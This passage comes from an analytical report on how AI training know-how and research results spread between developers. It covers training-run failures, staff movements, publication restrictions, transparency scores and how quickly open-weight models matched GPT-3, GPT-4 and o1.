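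The training itself also went wrong. The loss, which measures how badly the model predicts text, should fall during training, but sometimes it shot up. Zhang and colleagues noticed that this coincided with a sudden growth in the outputs of the network's last layer and with a scaling factor crashing to zero. OPT-175B's weights were 16-bit numbers, which can't represent very small values, so the software multiplied the loss by this factor to keep small adjustments from being rounded to zero.

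The engineers learned to restart from a checkpoint where the scaling factor was still at least 1 and after which the outputs would shrink. They then lowered the learning rate, which makes each adjustment to the weights smaller. Resetting the scaling factor fixed only some of the problems. When they tried a simpler training algorithm, it soon stopped making progress, so they switched back.

A rival with the final settings would still have to make choices like these, because the right checkpoint depends on how the run is going. *Interactive Training* (2025), which proposes software for adjusting runs in progress, acknowledges that two experts might intervene differently and end up with different models.

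Zhang and colleagues also found the Pile, a popular public collection of text, full of duplicates. They left out parts that seemed to make training unstable in tests on a 1.3-billion-parameter model.

Small tests didn't catch every problem, though. According to *Infrastructure and platforms for training*, a bug in the code that splits layers across GPUs spoiled some early tuning runs. The team abandoned one full-scale attempt, run 11, and changed its approach for run 12. Settings that worked on small models were not always right for the large one, and the team had 1,024 GPUs for three months, which left no time for a thorough search, so it followed other developers' published settings as closely as it could.

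Meta AI notes that research and development sometimes takes ten times as much compute as the final training run. In that case, a team that knew enough to skip half of the experiments would use about 45% less compute overall (6 units instead of 11, counting the final run as 1). Knowing which experiments to skip is probably the most valuable kind of know-how, and a paper about the finished model conveys little of it.

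### More chips, more failures

BLOOM, the model that Hugging Face's engineers described, was almost the same size as OPT-175B. BigScience, an open collaboration, started training it on 11 March 2022 on a French public supercomputer. The run took three and a half months on 384 A100s and had frequent spikes in the loss. Le Scao, Fan and colleagues name 35 major contributors in *BLOOM* and then list many more people by the part of the project they worked on, while the OPT paper has 19 authors. These lists don't show how much time anyone spent, so we can't tell from them how many people a run of this size needs.

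Engineers on other runs had similar problems. *LLM360 K2* (2025) describes hardware trouble almost every week on 480 GPUs, with four spare machines to swap in. The developers of *Compass* (2024), a model for South-east Asian languages, restarted training at least 20 times and never went more than about 12 days without an interruption. *Characterization of Large Language Model Development in the Datacenter* (2024) reports that developers usually restarted failed runs by hand and often took turns being on call.

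The more chips a training run uses, the more often something fails. When Meta trained Llama 3 405B on about 16,000 H100s, it had 419 failures in 54 days, or about one every three hours. At that rate, each GPU, together with its share of the surrounding equipment, would fail only about once every five or six years.

How much time a run loses to failures depends on how quickly the team recovers. Suppose it fails every three hours, restarting takes 30 minutes, and the software saves a checkpoint every 30 minutes, so each failure also destroys about 15 minutes of work. The run then loses a quarter of its time. With a five-minute restart and a checkpoint every ten minutes, it loses less than 6%.

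Automation handled 99% of the Llama 3 failures, leaving about four for people. Per GPU per day, that is roughly a hundredth of the manual restarts in the OPT run, although the two counts may use different definitions. So within about three years, Meta had automated much of what the OPT engineers did by hand.

*MegaScale* (Jiang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) describes software that ByteDance built to train models on more than 10,000 GPUs. It achieved 1.34 times the utilisation of Megatron-LM, Nvidia's open training library. That gain equals about three months of progress if the field's methods become 3× more efficient each year. It is much smaller than the 60-fold differences between developers that Mertens and colleagues measured, so keeping chips busy can explain only a small part of them.

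A newcomer also can't get all of this experience from small tests. *From Detection to Recovery Operational Analysis on LLM Pre-training with 504 GPUs*, a report from May 2026, describes a storage bottleneck that appeared when about 60 machines worked together but not in tests with two to four. Five organisations shared their measurements to find the cause, which, according to the report, none of them could have isolated alone.

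### What published code would have saved

Ben Cottier, who studied the spread of nine GPT-3-like models in 2022, tried to estimate how much engineering time publication saves. He looked mainly at OPT-175B and GPT-NeoX-20B, a smaller model from EleutherAI, a group of mostly part-time contributors.

| What publication provides | Project | Time saved, best guess | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3's training code, if OpenAI had published it | GPT-NeoX-20B | 2 months | 1–6 months |
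| GPT-3's training code, if OpenAI had published it | OPT-175B | 2 weeks | 1–6 weeks |
| A large enough dataset and the code to process it | GPT-NeoX-20B | 4 weeks | 1–10 weeks |
| GPT-3's settings, which OpenAI did publish | GPT-NeoX-20B | 2 weeks | 0–6 weeks |

Cottier's estimates are judgements based on a few project records. EleutherAI worked on its public code from December 2020 until it released the model in February 2022, and Cottier reasoned that having the original code would have saved much of the programming time. For OPT-175B, he used the logbook, which covers about 11 weeks. He knew that removing duplicates from the Pile had taken several days and guessed that all the data work took at least ten times as long.

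Cottier thinks that the missing code delayed EleutherAI about four times as long as Meta because Meta had more people with more experience. If he is right, know-how can partly replace publication, and a rival keeping its code private slows an experienced team much less than an inexperienced one. Cottier was also 90% confident that code published after a long delay speeds up the top developers by no more than a month.

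Publication can't fully replace know-how, though. The missing code and data together account for about three of EleutherAI's fourteen months, and even good code needs adapting. A researcher who had trained large models told Cottier that every company has somewhat different hardware and has to design its training around it.

### When engineers change employers

Unwritten know-how can still reach a rival when the people who have it change jobs. Nolan (2026), in *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*, reported figures from Zeki Data, a British company that tracked 20,900 people in research and advanced engineering jobs at ten companies.

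In the second quarter of 2023, DeepMind hired about 12 such people for each one who left. By the third quarter of 2026, it hired about two. In 2025, Meta hired 3 for each one who left, OpenAI 5.7 and Anthropic 22. DeepMind made 49% of such hires across Europe, the Middle East and Africa in 2022–23, but 18.6% in 2025–26. Of the people who left DeepMind in the latest 12 months, 25% went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI.

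Three in five leavers therefore took their experience to one of three wealthy competitors. Universities and small companies gained much less. If DeepMind withholds its papers but can't retain its staff, its secrecy will probably slow outsiders more than it slows its closest rivals. A few leavers started their own companies. Jeff Dean, who led the original Frozen chip proposal, left in August 2026 to found Discovery Loop with three colleagues.

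The number of DeepMind staff specialising in language models and multimodal systems (which handle images or sound as well as text) probably rose, even as their share fell. Zeki reports a net loss of expertise in these areas because 19.2% of leavers specialised in them, compared with only 15.6% of joiners. But DeepMind hired at least two people for each one who left, so for every 100 departures it would have lost about 19 of these specialists and gained about 31.

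Anthropic's high ratio partly reflects its growth of 152% a year, since new hires seldom leave right away. Zeki also relied on public information, which may miss some staff and can't show what each person knew.

Tom Hurd, Zeki's founder, said that the decline coincided with tighter publication rules at DeepMind. Zeki's researchers think the rules may have weakened one of DeepMind's main attractions. The *Financial Times* reported in April 2025 that DeepMind was reviewing papers more strictly and holding some work on generative AI for six months. The explanation is plausible, given how much researchers value publishing. One former engineer told Nolan that anyone who joined before 2023 thought they were joining a research lab, and was then asked to build products.

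But the timing doesn't settle the matter, because too much else changed in the same years. Employees interviewed for *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* (Nolan, 2026) blamed poaching by richer rivals, the chance to get shares in companies about to go public, and frustration at falling behind. They did not list publication rules among the main causes. One had been working 60-hour weeks for a long time. More than 580 Google employees signed a letter against a Pentagon contract, and a safety researcher resigned over it.

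The dates don't quite match either. Zeki's series starts two years before the *Financial Times* reported the new rules, and Nolan's figures don't separate the decline before April 2025 from the decline after it. It is also unclear why someone who wanted to publish more would choose Anthropic or OpenAI, which have their own commercial reasons to protect their methods.

DeepMind lost ground in language models, where the new rules mattered most, and gained in robotics and AI for science. This pattern fits the idea that the rules drove people away, but language-model specialists are also the people its rivals most want to hire, which could also explain it. Telling the two explanations apart would require comparing departures from affected and unaffected teams before and after the rules changed.

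### Courses, open libraries and AI-written kernels

Newcomers now have more help than the OPT engineers had. In August 2026, Argonne National Laboratory (2026), a US government lab, taught a course for people who know supercomputers but may never have trained a large language model. It covered failures, checkpoints and automatic restarts, and included code that works on more than one maker's chips and advice drawn from real training runs.

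Imbue, an AI company, trained a 70-billion-parameter model with a small team in a few months and then published a guide to setting up the machines. It also thanked five people at Voltage Park, a cloud company, and admitted that it couldn't have managed without their help, which readers of the guide don't have.

Some of the work may need fewer experts because AI systems can do it. Kernels are a good candidate, since a computer can check whether a new kernel gives the right answer and how fast it runs. AlphaEvolve, a 2025 system from Google DeepMind, uses this kind of testing to improve programs of many kinds. A language model proposes changes, automatic tests score the results, and the best programs become the starting point for more changes.

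A faster kernel shortens a training run only in proportion to the time the run spends on that kernel. If a kernel takes up 5% of the running time and becomes 25% faster, the whole run gets 1% shorter. An untuned method can gain far more. If its slowest step takes 80% of the time and a new kernel makes that step 20 times faster, as Gu and Dao's program did for Mamba's central step, the whole run would take about a quarter as long. So cheap AI-written kernels might speed up unusual methods more than transformers, which engineers have tuned for years, and that would weaken the hardware lottery.

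### AI agents as research engineers

Agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision, have done well on several tests with automatic scoring. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) cite evaluations in which agents beat human experts at speeding up the training of small language models and at using weaker models to train stronger ones. Most research questions have no automatic score, so Kirgis and colleagues designed a different test in mid-2026.

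They took the central questions of two unpublished papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One paper was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other about detecting changes in data that make a model unreliable. An agent built on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each question for six days, with $3,000 of model credit, GPU time and web access. The original authors then graded the agent's paper as they would a conference submission.

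The agents ran hundreds of experiments, repaired rented GPU machines that kept crashing, and produced finished papers. They overcame every technical obstacle except one bug in the agent software, which people had to fix. Nine of the eleven colleagues Kirgis et al. surveyed beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck in a loop of errors.

The original authors nevertheless rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had started with sensible ideas, similar to the authors' own, but dropped the most ambitious ones within ten hours after small, weak tests. One agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. AI reviewers pointed out many of the same faults as the human experts, but the agents responded by adding caveats instead of changing their approach. They finished with more than half of their model credit unspent.

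Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the experiments with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and got similar results. Two papers are still a very small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written them and may have preferred their own approach. But the agents' main weakness was judgement about experiments, which was also the hardest skill to learn from a published recipe. Meta's engineers had to decide when to give up on run 11, and these agents were poor at decisions like that.

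The test is weaker evidence about very large runs. The agents used hundreds of GPU-hours, while the OPT run used about 800,000, so they never encountered the faults that appear only when many machines work together. *Interactive Training* warns that AI agents may not have seen enough examples of experts intervening in a run to do it reliably. Few logbooks are public, so a company that has kept records of its own runs for years would have much better material for teaching agents to intervene.

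Kirgis and colleagues also don't know how much frontier progress depends on open-ended research and how much comes from steadily improving a known score, which agents already do well. In July 2026, OpenAI said that GPT-5.6 Sol had helped with the later training of a smaller model and saved its researchers several weeks. Kirgis and colleagues point out that the 81-page system card, OpenAI's technical report on the release, doesn't mention this contribution, so outsiders have little to check the claim against.

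## Publication data: how much AI companies now withhold

AI companies used to disclose much more in their technical reports. When Google researchers introduced the transformer in *Attention Is All You Need* (2017), they published the design, the training settings and the code. Any competitor could build on it, and OpenAI did with its GPT models.

OpenAI's 2020 paper on GPT-3 still gave the number of parameters (175 billion), the number of layers, the batch sizes, the learning rates, the mix of training data and the compute. OpenAI withheld the code and the weights, but Meta's engineers followed many of the published settings when they trained OPT-175B.

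The GPT-4 report of March 2023 is about a hundred pages long and mostly covers test results and risks. OpenAI left out the model's size, the hardware, the training compute, how it assembled the data and the training method. It cited competition and safety, and said it planned to share further details with outside parties who could advise on what to publish. Since both are reasons to withhold details, nobody outside the company can tell how much each one mattered.

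Three papers are too few to establish a trend, and Meta and DeepSeek have since described large models in far more detail than OpenAI gave for GPT-4.

### DeepMind's six-month embargo

In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that Google DeepMind had also made it harder for its scientists to publish. The newspaper had spoken to seven current and former DeepMind scientists, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025).

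The main change was a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI (systems that produce text, images and the like). The company also added approvals. Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025) quotes the newspaper's report that researchers often had to convince several staff members that a paper was worth publishing, according to two people with knowledge of the matter. One current researcher could not imagine the company releasing the transformer paper for general use now. A former researcher told the newspaper that the company's priorities had shifted, as Xataka On's *A Google Innovation Was Crucial for the GPT Models* also reports.

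DeepMind blocked some papers altogether. ITdaily's *Gemini Above All* lists two kinds, papers with sensitive details of the Gemini models and papers with comparisons that made Gemini look bad. Blocking the first kind keeps methods from rivals, but blocking the second hardly slows them, because a rival learns no method from hearing that its model beat Gemini. It instead deprives customers and outside researchers of the comparisons.

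DeepMind told the *Financial Times* that it was committed to advancing AI research and that its updated policies preserved its teams' ability to publish. Both accounts can be true, since a lab can publish hundreds of papers a year and still hold back the few that competitors most want. The insiders had no reason to be neutral, but several described similar changes. None of this reporting gives the number of papers DeepMind delayed or blocked, and the effect depends on how many it treats as strategic.

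The embargo would show up in annual paper counts only in its first year. Suppose DeepMind finishes 100 strategic papers a year at a steady rate and starts to hold each one for six months. It would publish 50 in the first year and 100 in every later year, the same as before the embargo, although each paper would still come out six months late.

Google's publishing choices matter more than most companies' because it publishes so much. Its researchers wrote nearly one in seven of the industry's AI papers, according to *Analyzing the Impact of Companies on AI Research Based on Publications* (2023), while most of the companies outside the top ten had published very few. If Google still had that share and halved its output, the industry's total would fall by about 7%.

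Google has also been slow to publish safety information. It released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 without a model card, the document that describes how a developer built and tested a model. Fortune's *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of breach of trust* (2025) reports that a simplified six-page card followed three weeks later. Google had promised at an international summit in 2024 to publicly report its models' capabilities and risks. A late model card has little effect on how fast rivals catch up, but for those three weeks people could use the model without knowing how Google had tested it.

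### Companies that never published

Many AI companies had never published research. In July 2026, Quentin Loisel, Alejandro Sandoval-Lentisco and John Ioannidis, a Stanford professor known for criticising unreliable medical research, posted *Negligible participation in the scientific literature of AI unicorn startups*, a study of 317 AI companies valued at $1 billion or more.

Herald Business' *Over half of AI unicorns have published zero research papers* reports that 166 of 317 AI unicorns, or 52%, had never led a research paper. Of the 919,486 AI papers published worldwide in 2025, the 317 companies led 950, about one in a thousand. Sixteen companies wrote 60% of the group's papers and received 92% of its citations, with OpenAI alone receiving 39% of the citations. Only eight of OpenAI's roughly 4,500 employees had written five or more of the papers included in the analysis.

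Grasso (2026) explains in *Valgono miliardi, ma non pubblicano ricerche* that a company "led" a paper if one of its researchers was the first or last author. The count covers preprints (papers posted before peer review) as well as peer-reviewed work, so publication delays at journals don't explain the low numbers. But it leaves out papers led by a university partner, along with blog posts, code and trained models. Loisel and colleagues, whose study is itself a preprint, acknowledge that they would have missed researchers who didn't disclose their employer.

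The choice of companies matters more than any of this. All 317 are privately held, so Google, Meta and Microsoft are missing. Many of those included may sell products built on someone else's model and have no new methods to hide. A company that does no research scores zero, the same as one that hides all its research.

The totals don't show a retreat from publishing either. Grasso gives a total of 2,077 papers for the whole collection, which goes back to 1998. If the 950 papers from 2025 were counted in the same way, 46% of the collection came out that year. The companies would then probably have been publishing more than ever, although many of them are young and had few researchers until recently.

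The study is more useful as evidence about incentives. Loisel and colleagues found almost no correlation (0.017) between a company's valuation and the number of papers it had led, so investors don't seem to reward publication. Grasso adds that a drug company can publish a discovery and still protect it with a patent, but that patents work much less well in AI. Google patented parts of the transformer, but the rest of the industry used it for free.

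### The transparency index

The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores developers on whether they disclose 100 items of information about their main model. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) reports average scores of 37 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and about 40 in 2025. The method changed each time, so the rise and fall in scores may not reflect changes in how much developers disclosed.

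In 2023 the researchers relied on what companies had already made public. In 2024 they asked each company to write a report, and companies disclosed new information on an average of 16.6 items each, which accounts for much of that year's rise. In 2025 the researchers rewrote many of the items and added companies such as xAI, DeepSeek and Alibaba. Six of the 13 companies didn't supply a report, so the researchers searched for the information themselves.

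Wan and colleagues list the change for six companies whose scores fell:

| Company | Change in score, 2024 to 2025 | Supplied its own report in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | −2 | Yes |
| Anthropic | −5 | No |
| Google | −6 | Yes |
| OpenAI | −14 | Yes |
| Meta | −29 | Yes |
| Mistral | −37 | No |

These six lost 15.5 points on average, so secretive newcomers can't be the whole explanation. But Meta and Mistral account for 71% of the combined loss. The new items alone could have caused falls as small as two to six points, and Mistral might have scored higher if it had written a report. The evidence of a real change is stronger for Meta, which did write a report and still lost almost half its score.

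A few companies certainly withdrew information. AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, disclosed its training compute and energy use in 2024 but not in 2025. IBM, by contrast, scored 95 in 2025, the highest score so far. IBM sells mainly to other businesses, and companies that do so scored well above those that sell to consumers.

Even a perfect version of the index would be a poor measure of how much useful information reaches rivals. A policy on protecting whistleblowers earns as many points as the training code, and three items concern energy, carbon emissions and water. DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba averaged only 30 points, although anyone can download their models' weights, which are more useful to a competitor than a usage policy.

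Some of the items do bear on the pace of progress, such as whether users can see a model's reasoning text and which other models the developer built on, for example as teachers for distillation. Companies disclosed least about training data, training compute, and how people use their models. Secrecy about compute also makes the effects of secrecy harder to study, because estimates of algorithmic progress depend on compute figures.

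### What researchers publish after moving to industry

Two teams of economists have followed large samples of individual researchers to see what happens when they change employers, instead of counting each company's papers.

*Attention (And Money) Is All You Need* (Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues, 2026) linked publication records to the US Census Bureau's employment data for 42,000 AI researchers. It compared people who left a university for industry with people who moved between universities, because both groups had shown they were willing to change jobs. It matched the two groups by field, age and year. *The Race between Academia and Industry for AI Researchers* (Miserocchi, Noray and Wu, 2026) used conference papers and online career profiles for about 150,000 computer scientists worldwide.

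| | Akcigit and colleagues | Miserocchi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Who moved | From US universities to industry, 2004–2018 | To Alphabet, Meta, Amazon, Apple, Microsoft or IBM |
| Comparison group | Movers between academic jobs | Researchers who took tenure-track posts |
| All papers per year | About 65% fewer after three years | About 57% fewer after five years |
| AI papers | Not separated | About 46% fewer |
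| Patents per year | About 530% more after three years | Not studied |

The agreement between the two studies is good evidence that people publish much less in industry than they would have at a university. But neither team could assign jobs at random, and researchers who are tired of writing papers may be the most likely to leave. Akcigit and colleagues found no sign that their two groups were already diverging before the move. Miserocchi and colleagues did see a difference, with future employees of the big companies publishing more and more in the years before they left. Their estimate exaggerates the effect of the job if these researchers were trying to attract an offer, since their output would have dropped back anyway, and understates it if their output would have kept rising.

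The patent figure looks large because academics so rarely patent. The chance that a mover had any patent in a given year rose by only 6 percentage points. Inventors must also describe an invention publicly to patent it, so part of the shift is from knowledge that anyone can use to knowledge that others can read but may need permission to use.

In the same data, industry's share of all AI researchers in the United States rose from 48% in 2001 to 68% in 2019, while its share of AI papers rose only from 27% to 32%. These shares imply that the average industry researcher wrote about 40% as many papers as the average academic in 2001 and about 22% as many in 2019. Akcigit and colleagues count everyone outside universities as industry, including people in hospitals, so these figures don't cover AI developers alone.

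All the moves that Akcigit and colleagues studied took place by 2018, and their data end in 2021. Most of the papers in the other study also predate the rise of large language models. Both studies therefore measure the ordinary difference between companies and universities, and can't measure how much further companies tightened their rules after GPT-4.

Miserocchi and colleagues estimate that about 1,050 fewer AI papers are published each year, and almost 2,000 fewer papers in other areas of computer science, because researchers chose the big companies over academic jobs. But they also found that the researchers who joined the companies wrote more AI papers that ranked among the most cited tenth, although they wrote fewer high-impact papers in other areas. The companies' hiring therefore removed many ordinary AI papers from the public literature but seems to have added some important ones,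 perhaps because good researchers had more compute and better colleagues there. If important papers are the ones that embargoes now delay, recent losses could be worse than a count of papers suggests.

### American and Chinese developers

Until recently, American companies published more influential research than Chinese companies. *Who is leading in AI?* (2023) reports that Google and Microsoft received the most citations in both 2010–2016 and 2017–2023. But Chinese companies were improving. Tencent rose from fewer than 10 citations per author in the earlier period to more than 30 in the later one, about level with Microsoft.

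According to Grasso, the Chinese companies among the 317 private companies now publish more consistently than the American ones. The Chinese company Megvii led 53 papers with more than 200 citations each, while OpenAI led 30. But Megvii works on facial recognition, so its record is weak evidence of how Chinese developers of language models publish.

DeepSeek has published its models' weights and explained its main design choices, yet both it and Alibaba scored below average on the transparency index. American companies scored slightly higher than others, mostly because they disclosed more about matters such as usage policies. Compared with Chinese developers, American developers seem to share more of what a customer or regulator wants to know and less of what a competitor can use.

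There is no clear sign that this changed in 2026. Moonshot AI, one of the Chinese companies in the study, released the weights of its new Kimi K3 model that summer. But one release doesn't show what the other Chinese developers are doing, and weights don't reveal how a developer trained the model. Chinese developers may have been open partly because they were behind. A company that is behind has fewer secrets worth keeping and gains users and reputation by giving its models away, so Chinese developers might stop being open if one of them took the lead.

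### Whether fewer papers mean slower progress

Counts of papers miss much of what companies release. Grasso reports that people at Hugging Face speak of the "blogification" of research, in which companies announce a model in a blog post or technical report and put the code or data online. This is quicker than peer review. A competitor may learn more from working code than from a paper, but a blog post can be little more than an advertisement.

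The rest of the field still publishes heavily, and its output has grown rapidly since ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. The 1,050 missing papers are equal to about 0.1% of the number of AI papers published in 2025. This percentage somewhat understates the loss, because the missing papers would have gone to selective conferences, while the total includes much minor work. A hundred thousand extra papers from people without much compute might not make up for one withheld paper on how to train a frontier model.

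The five-lab example from the theory of spillovers shows roughly how a fall in publication could affect lab output. At first, 90% of each lab's results reach the others. Suppose the labs do as much research as before but publish 65% less of it, the same drop that Akcigit and colleagues found for individual researchers. If nothing leaks, about 32% of the results reach the other labs, and each lab's output falls by about 30% (with *φ* at 0.5). If rivals still learn half of the results no longer published, through blog posts, released models or newly hired staff, about 61% get through and output falls by 14%. Publication data can help estimate the drop in publishing, but not the share of withheld results that leaks.

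Even the 65% is probably too high for this purpose. Researchers who join a company may write fewer papers because their job is to build products, so some of the missing papers may reflect research that was never done. Less research could also slow progress in methods, but requiring companies to publish their results wouldn't fix that.

Withholding has not obviously slowed progress so far. Estimates of efficiency gains in 2023–2025, when the leading American companies were disclosing less, are mostly higher than the older estimate of 3× a year, though the methods differ and companies were also spending far more on research. Progress was still clearly fast, but the same spending may have achieved more if companies had published more of their work.

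## Replication histories: how long an unpublished advance stays exclusive

The replication lag is the time between one developer first achieving a result and another independently matching it. It is a more direct measure of how long a withheld advance stays exclusive than paper counts, which show only how much companies withhold.

OpenAI disclosed less about GPT-4 in 2023 than about GPT-3 in 2020, and less again about o1, its first reasoning model, in 2024, when it hid even the model's reasoning text. This makes the three models useful to compare.

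### GPT-3: published method, withheld weights

Ben Cottier's 2022 study for Rethink Priorities, *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, also dated the first matches to GPT-3. OpenAI published the GPT-3 paper in May 2020. DeepMind had built a better model, Gopher, by December, seven months later, but published nothing about it for another year. Meta released OPT-175B in May 2022, 23 months after GPT-3. It was the first successful attempt to copy GPT-3 and the first equally good model whose weights outside researchers could get by applying. It scored about 2% lower than GPT-3 on average across 14 tests, which only just met Cottier's standard for a match.

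DeepMind and Google already had the chips, data and engineers, but in Cottier's view they had not realised how useful a very large language model would be, or how predictably it would improve with scale. Other developers mainly lacked compute and, after that, people with the right experience.

Waiting made GPT-3 much cheaper to replicate. Cottier estimated that compute, including experiments and failed attempts, cost OpenAI about $49 million for GPT-3 and Meta about $6 million for OPT-175B. Meta's final run used more operations than OpenAI's (4.3 × 10²³ against 3.1 × 10²³), but Meta had newer chips and could use public software for large training runs. OpenAI's published settings helped less. Cottier thought that knowing all of them saved a follower about 8% of its compute costs (90% range 1–20%).

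He also estimated what would have happened if OpenAI had published neither GPT-3 nor its work on scaling laws, the formulas that predict how a model improves with size, data and compute. His best guess was that another developer would have discovered one or the other about six months later (range 1 to 18 months). His interviewees gave reasons for both a longer and a shorter estimate. One researcher thought GPT-3 had pushed other developers forward by about a year. Geoffrey Irving of DeepMind said his colleagues had already begun to build larger language models, though GPT-3 "did add an organizational push".

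The estimate suggests a limit on what secrecy could have achieved. Roughly,

time alone = the shorter of (publication delay, time to independent discovery) + time to build

Suppose independent discovery takes six months and building a rival model takes seven, as it did for Gopher. If the leader publishes immediately, it has the only such model for seven months. Delaying publication by four months extends that to 11 months. A two-year delay extends it to only 13, because somebody else makes the discovery after six months. Cottier estimates that OpenAI delayed its paper by about four months. DeepMind delayed the Gopher paper by nine.

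The formula also explains why withholding only the method may do little to delay the strongest rivals. DeepMind mostly needed to know that the approach worked, and OpenAI would have revealed that even if it had released the product without a paper.

### GPT-4: almost nothing published

When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, open-weight developers had not yet matched its predecessor. According to the research firm SemiAnalysis, the first open model to approach the frontier was Meta's Llama 2 70B, which the firm compares with GPT-3.5 Turbo rather than GPT-4.

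Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that GPT-4 led the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, for roughly a year. Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook it in early 2024. According to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, the lead has changed 17 times since then, and the median model held it for about seven weeks. The seven-week figure does not measure replication lag, because a lead also ends when the same company releases a better model.

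Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in July 2024, was the first open-weight model to match the original GPT-4. TIME put the lag at about 16 months. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?*, which used a separate benchmark, WeirdML, also found a lag of more than a year.

Meta could match GPT-4 without OpenAI's methods because it could use more compute. GPT-4 took about 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations to train. The 16,000 H100s that trained Llama 3.1 405B would have done about 3 × 10²⁵ in the 54 days for which Meta reported failures, assuming 40% utilisation. The 16 months between the two releases include the time Meta needed to buy and connect those chips. If OpenAI had published everything about GPT-4 in 2023, Meta might have finished sooner, but it would still have needed a cluster of similar size or much better methods.

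### o1 and R1: a rival publishes the method

OpenAI previewed o1 in September 2024 and released the full version that December. It disclosed that it had used large-scale reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts and training strengthens whatever earned a reward. It also showed that scores rose with more of this training and with more time spent reasoning. But it didn't publish the full training method, and users saw only a summary of the model's reasoning. OpenAI gave competitive advantage as one reason for hiding the full text.

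DeepSeek previewed a reasoning model of its own in November. In January 2025, four months after OpenAI's preview, it released R1 with open weights and a paper that described the training:

1. DeepSeek started with V3, its ordinary language model, and gave it problems in subjects such as maths and programming, with answers that a program could check.
2. The model wrote several answers to each problem. Correct answers earned a reward, as did putting the reasoning in the required format.
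3. Training then strengthened the answers that did better than the average for that problem and weakened the rest.

Suppose the model gives eight answers and two are right. If a right answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0, the average reward is 0.25. Each right answer is 0.75 above the average, and each wrong one is 0.25 below it. DeepSeek's algorithm, GRPO, divides these differences by the spread of the rewards (0.43 here), so the right answers count for about +1.7 and the wrong ones for −0.6. Older algorithms usually trained a second large model to judge how well the first was doing. GRPO doesn't need this second model, which saves computation.

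This was enough to produce long reasoning without any worked examples. During training, an experimental version called R1-Zero improved from 15.6% to 71.0% on AIME, an American maths competition. Its reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed languages, so DeepSeek first trained R1 itself on several thousand worked examples. The paper also described two failed approaches, which saved other developers from spending compute on them. DeepSeek did not release the training data or code.

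DeepSeek seems to have found much of the approach behind o1 independently. In February 2024, seven months before OpenAI previewed o1, it published GRPO, a reinforcement learning method it had used to improve a model's maths. OpenAI's launch then showed that using much more reinforcement learning would bring further gains.

R1 came close to o1 but did not match it on every test. In DeepSeek's tests, R1 scored 79.8% on AIME, compared with 79.2% for o1, but 71.5% on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions on which o1 scored 75.7%. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* calls R1 the first really capable open reasoning model but finds that it had not fully caught up. An update in May 2025 scored 142.2 on the ECI, about level with o1's 142.7. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) estimates that R1 took 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train and speculates that o1 took ten times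 as many.

Within days of R1's release, Hugging Face began an open project to reproduce the data and code that the release had left out. Several Chinese companies then released open-weight models too, and Baidu cited DeepSeek when it dropped its policy of keeping models closed. By July 2025, Alibaba's open-weight Qwen3 had passed o1's ECI score using about as much training compute as R1.

The frontier didn't visibly speed up, though. Epoch AI finds that the top ECI score has risen in a straight line, by 14 points a year, since September 2024. If publishing R1's method had greatly accelerated the leading companies, the line should have become steeper in 2025. A modest change would be hard to see, because only two of the models on the line came out before R1.

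### Comparing the three

| | GPT-3 | GPT-4 | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First public | May 2020 | March 2023 | September 2024 (preview) |
| What OpenAI kept back | Weights and code | Weights, code and nearly all of the method | Weights, code, most of the method and the reasoning text |
| First rival to beat it | Gopher, 7 months (public after 19) | Claude 3 Opus, about 12 months | Gemini 2.5 Pro, 6.5 months (3.5 after the full version) |
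| First open-weight match | OPT-175B, 23 months | Llama 3.1 405B, 16 months | R1, 4 months (close); updated R1, 8 months (about level) |
| Open model's training compute compared with OpenAI's | About 1.4× | At least 1.4× (rough calculation) | About a tenth (speculative) |

Of these models, OpenAI disclosed the most about GPT-3 and the least about o1, yet open-weight models took the longest to match GPT-3 and the least time to match o1. This doesn't mean that secrecy speeds up replication, because many more companies had the money, chips and experience to follow OpenAI in 2024 than in 2020, and after ChatGPT they were all paying attention.

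An unpublished advance also stays exclusive for much less time if rivals can use it cheaply once they work it out than if they need a new data centre. To match GPT-3 or GPT-4, a developer had to train an enormous model from the beginning. To match o1, DeepSeek could add a comparatively cheap stage of training to a model it already had, V3. *How far behind is open-source AI?* uses an index from the firm Artificial Analysis and puts V3 almost ten months behind the closed models when it came out in December 2024. R1, built on V3, followed less than a month later. *How far behind are open models?*, which uses a different set of tests, finds that the gap between open and closed models was at its smallest around then.

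### How far behind open-weight models are now

Open-weight models give the best continuing record of how long replication takes, because anyone can test them. In October 2025, Epoch AI found that the best of them trailed the closed frontier by an average of three months on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). It puts the average gap since January 2026 at four months, or 8 ECI points.

The gap in points doesn't convert neatly into a gap in months. The best models improve in jumps, so a small difference in score can change the lag by months. Eight points is about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart. Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model that Moonshot AI released in April 2026, scored 151.6. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had passed that score at least five months earlier. The uncertainty range for Kimi K2.6 runs from 148 to 159, which includes GPT-5.5's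 central estimate.

The lag also varies with the test:

| Test | Date | Open-weight lag |
|---|---|---|
| ECI | To October 2025 | 3 months |
| ECI | Since January 2026 | 4 months |
| Public benchmarks | 2026 | 4–6 months |
| Private benchmarks | 2026 | 8–10 months |
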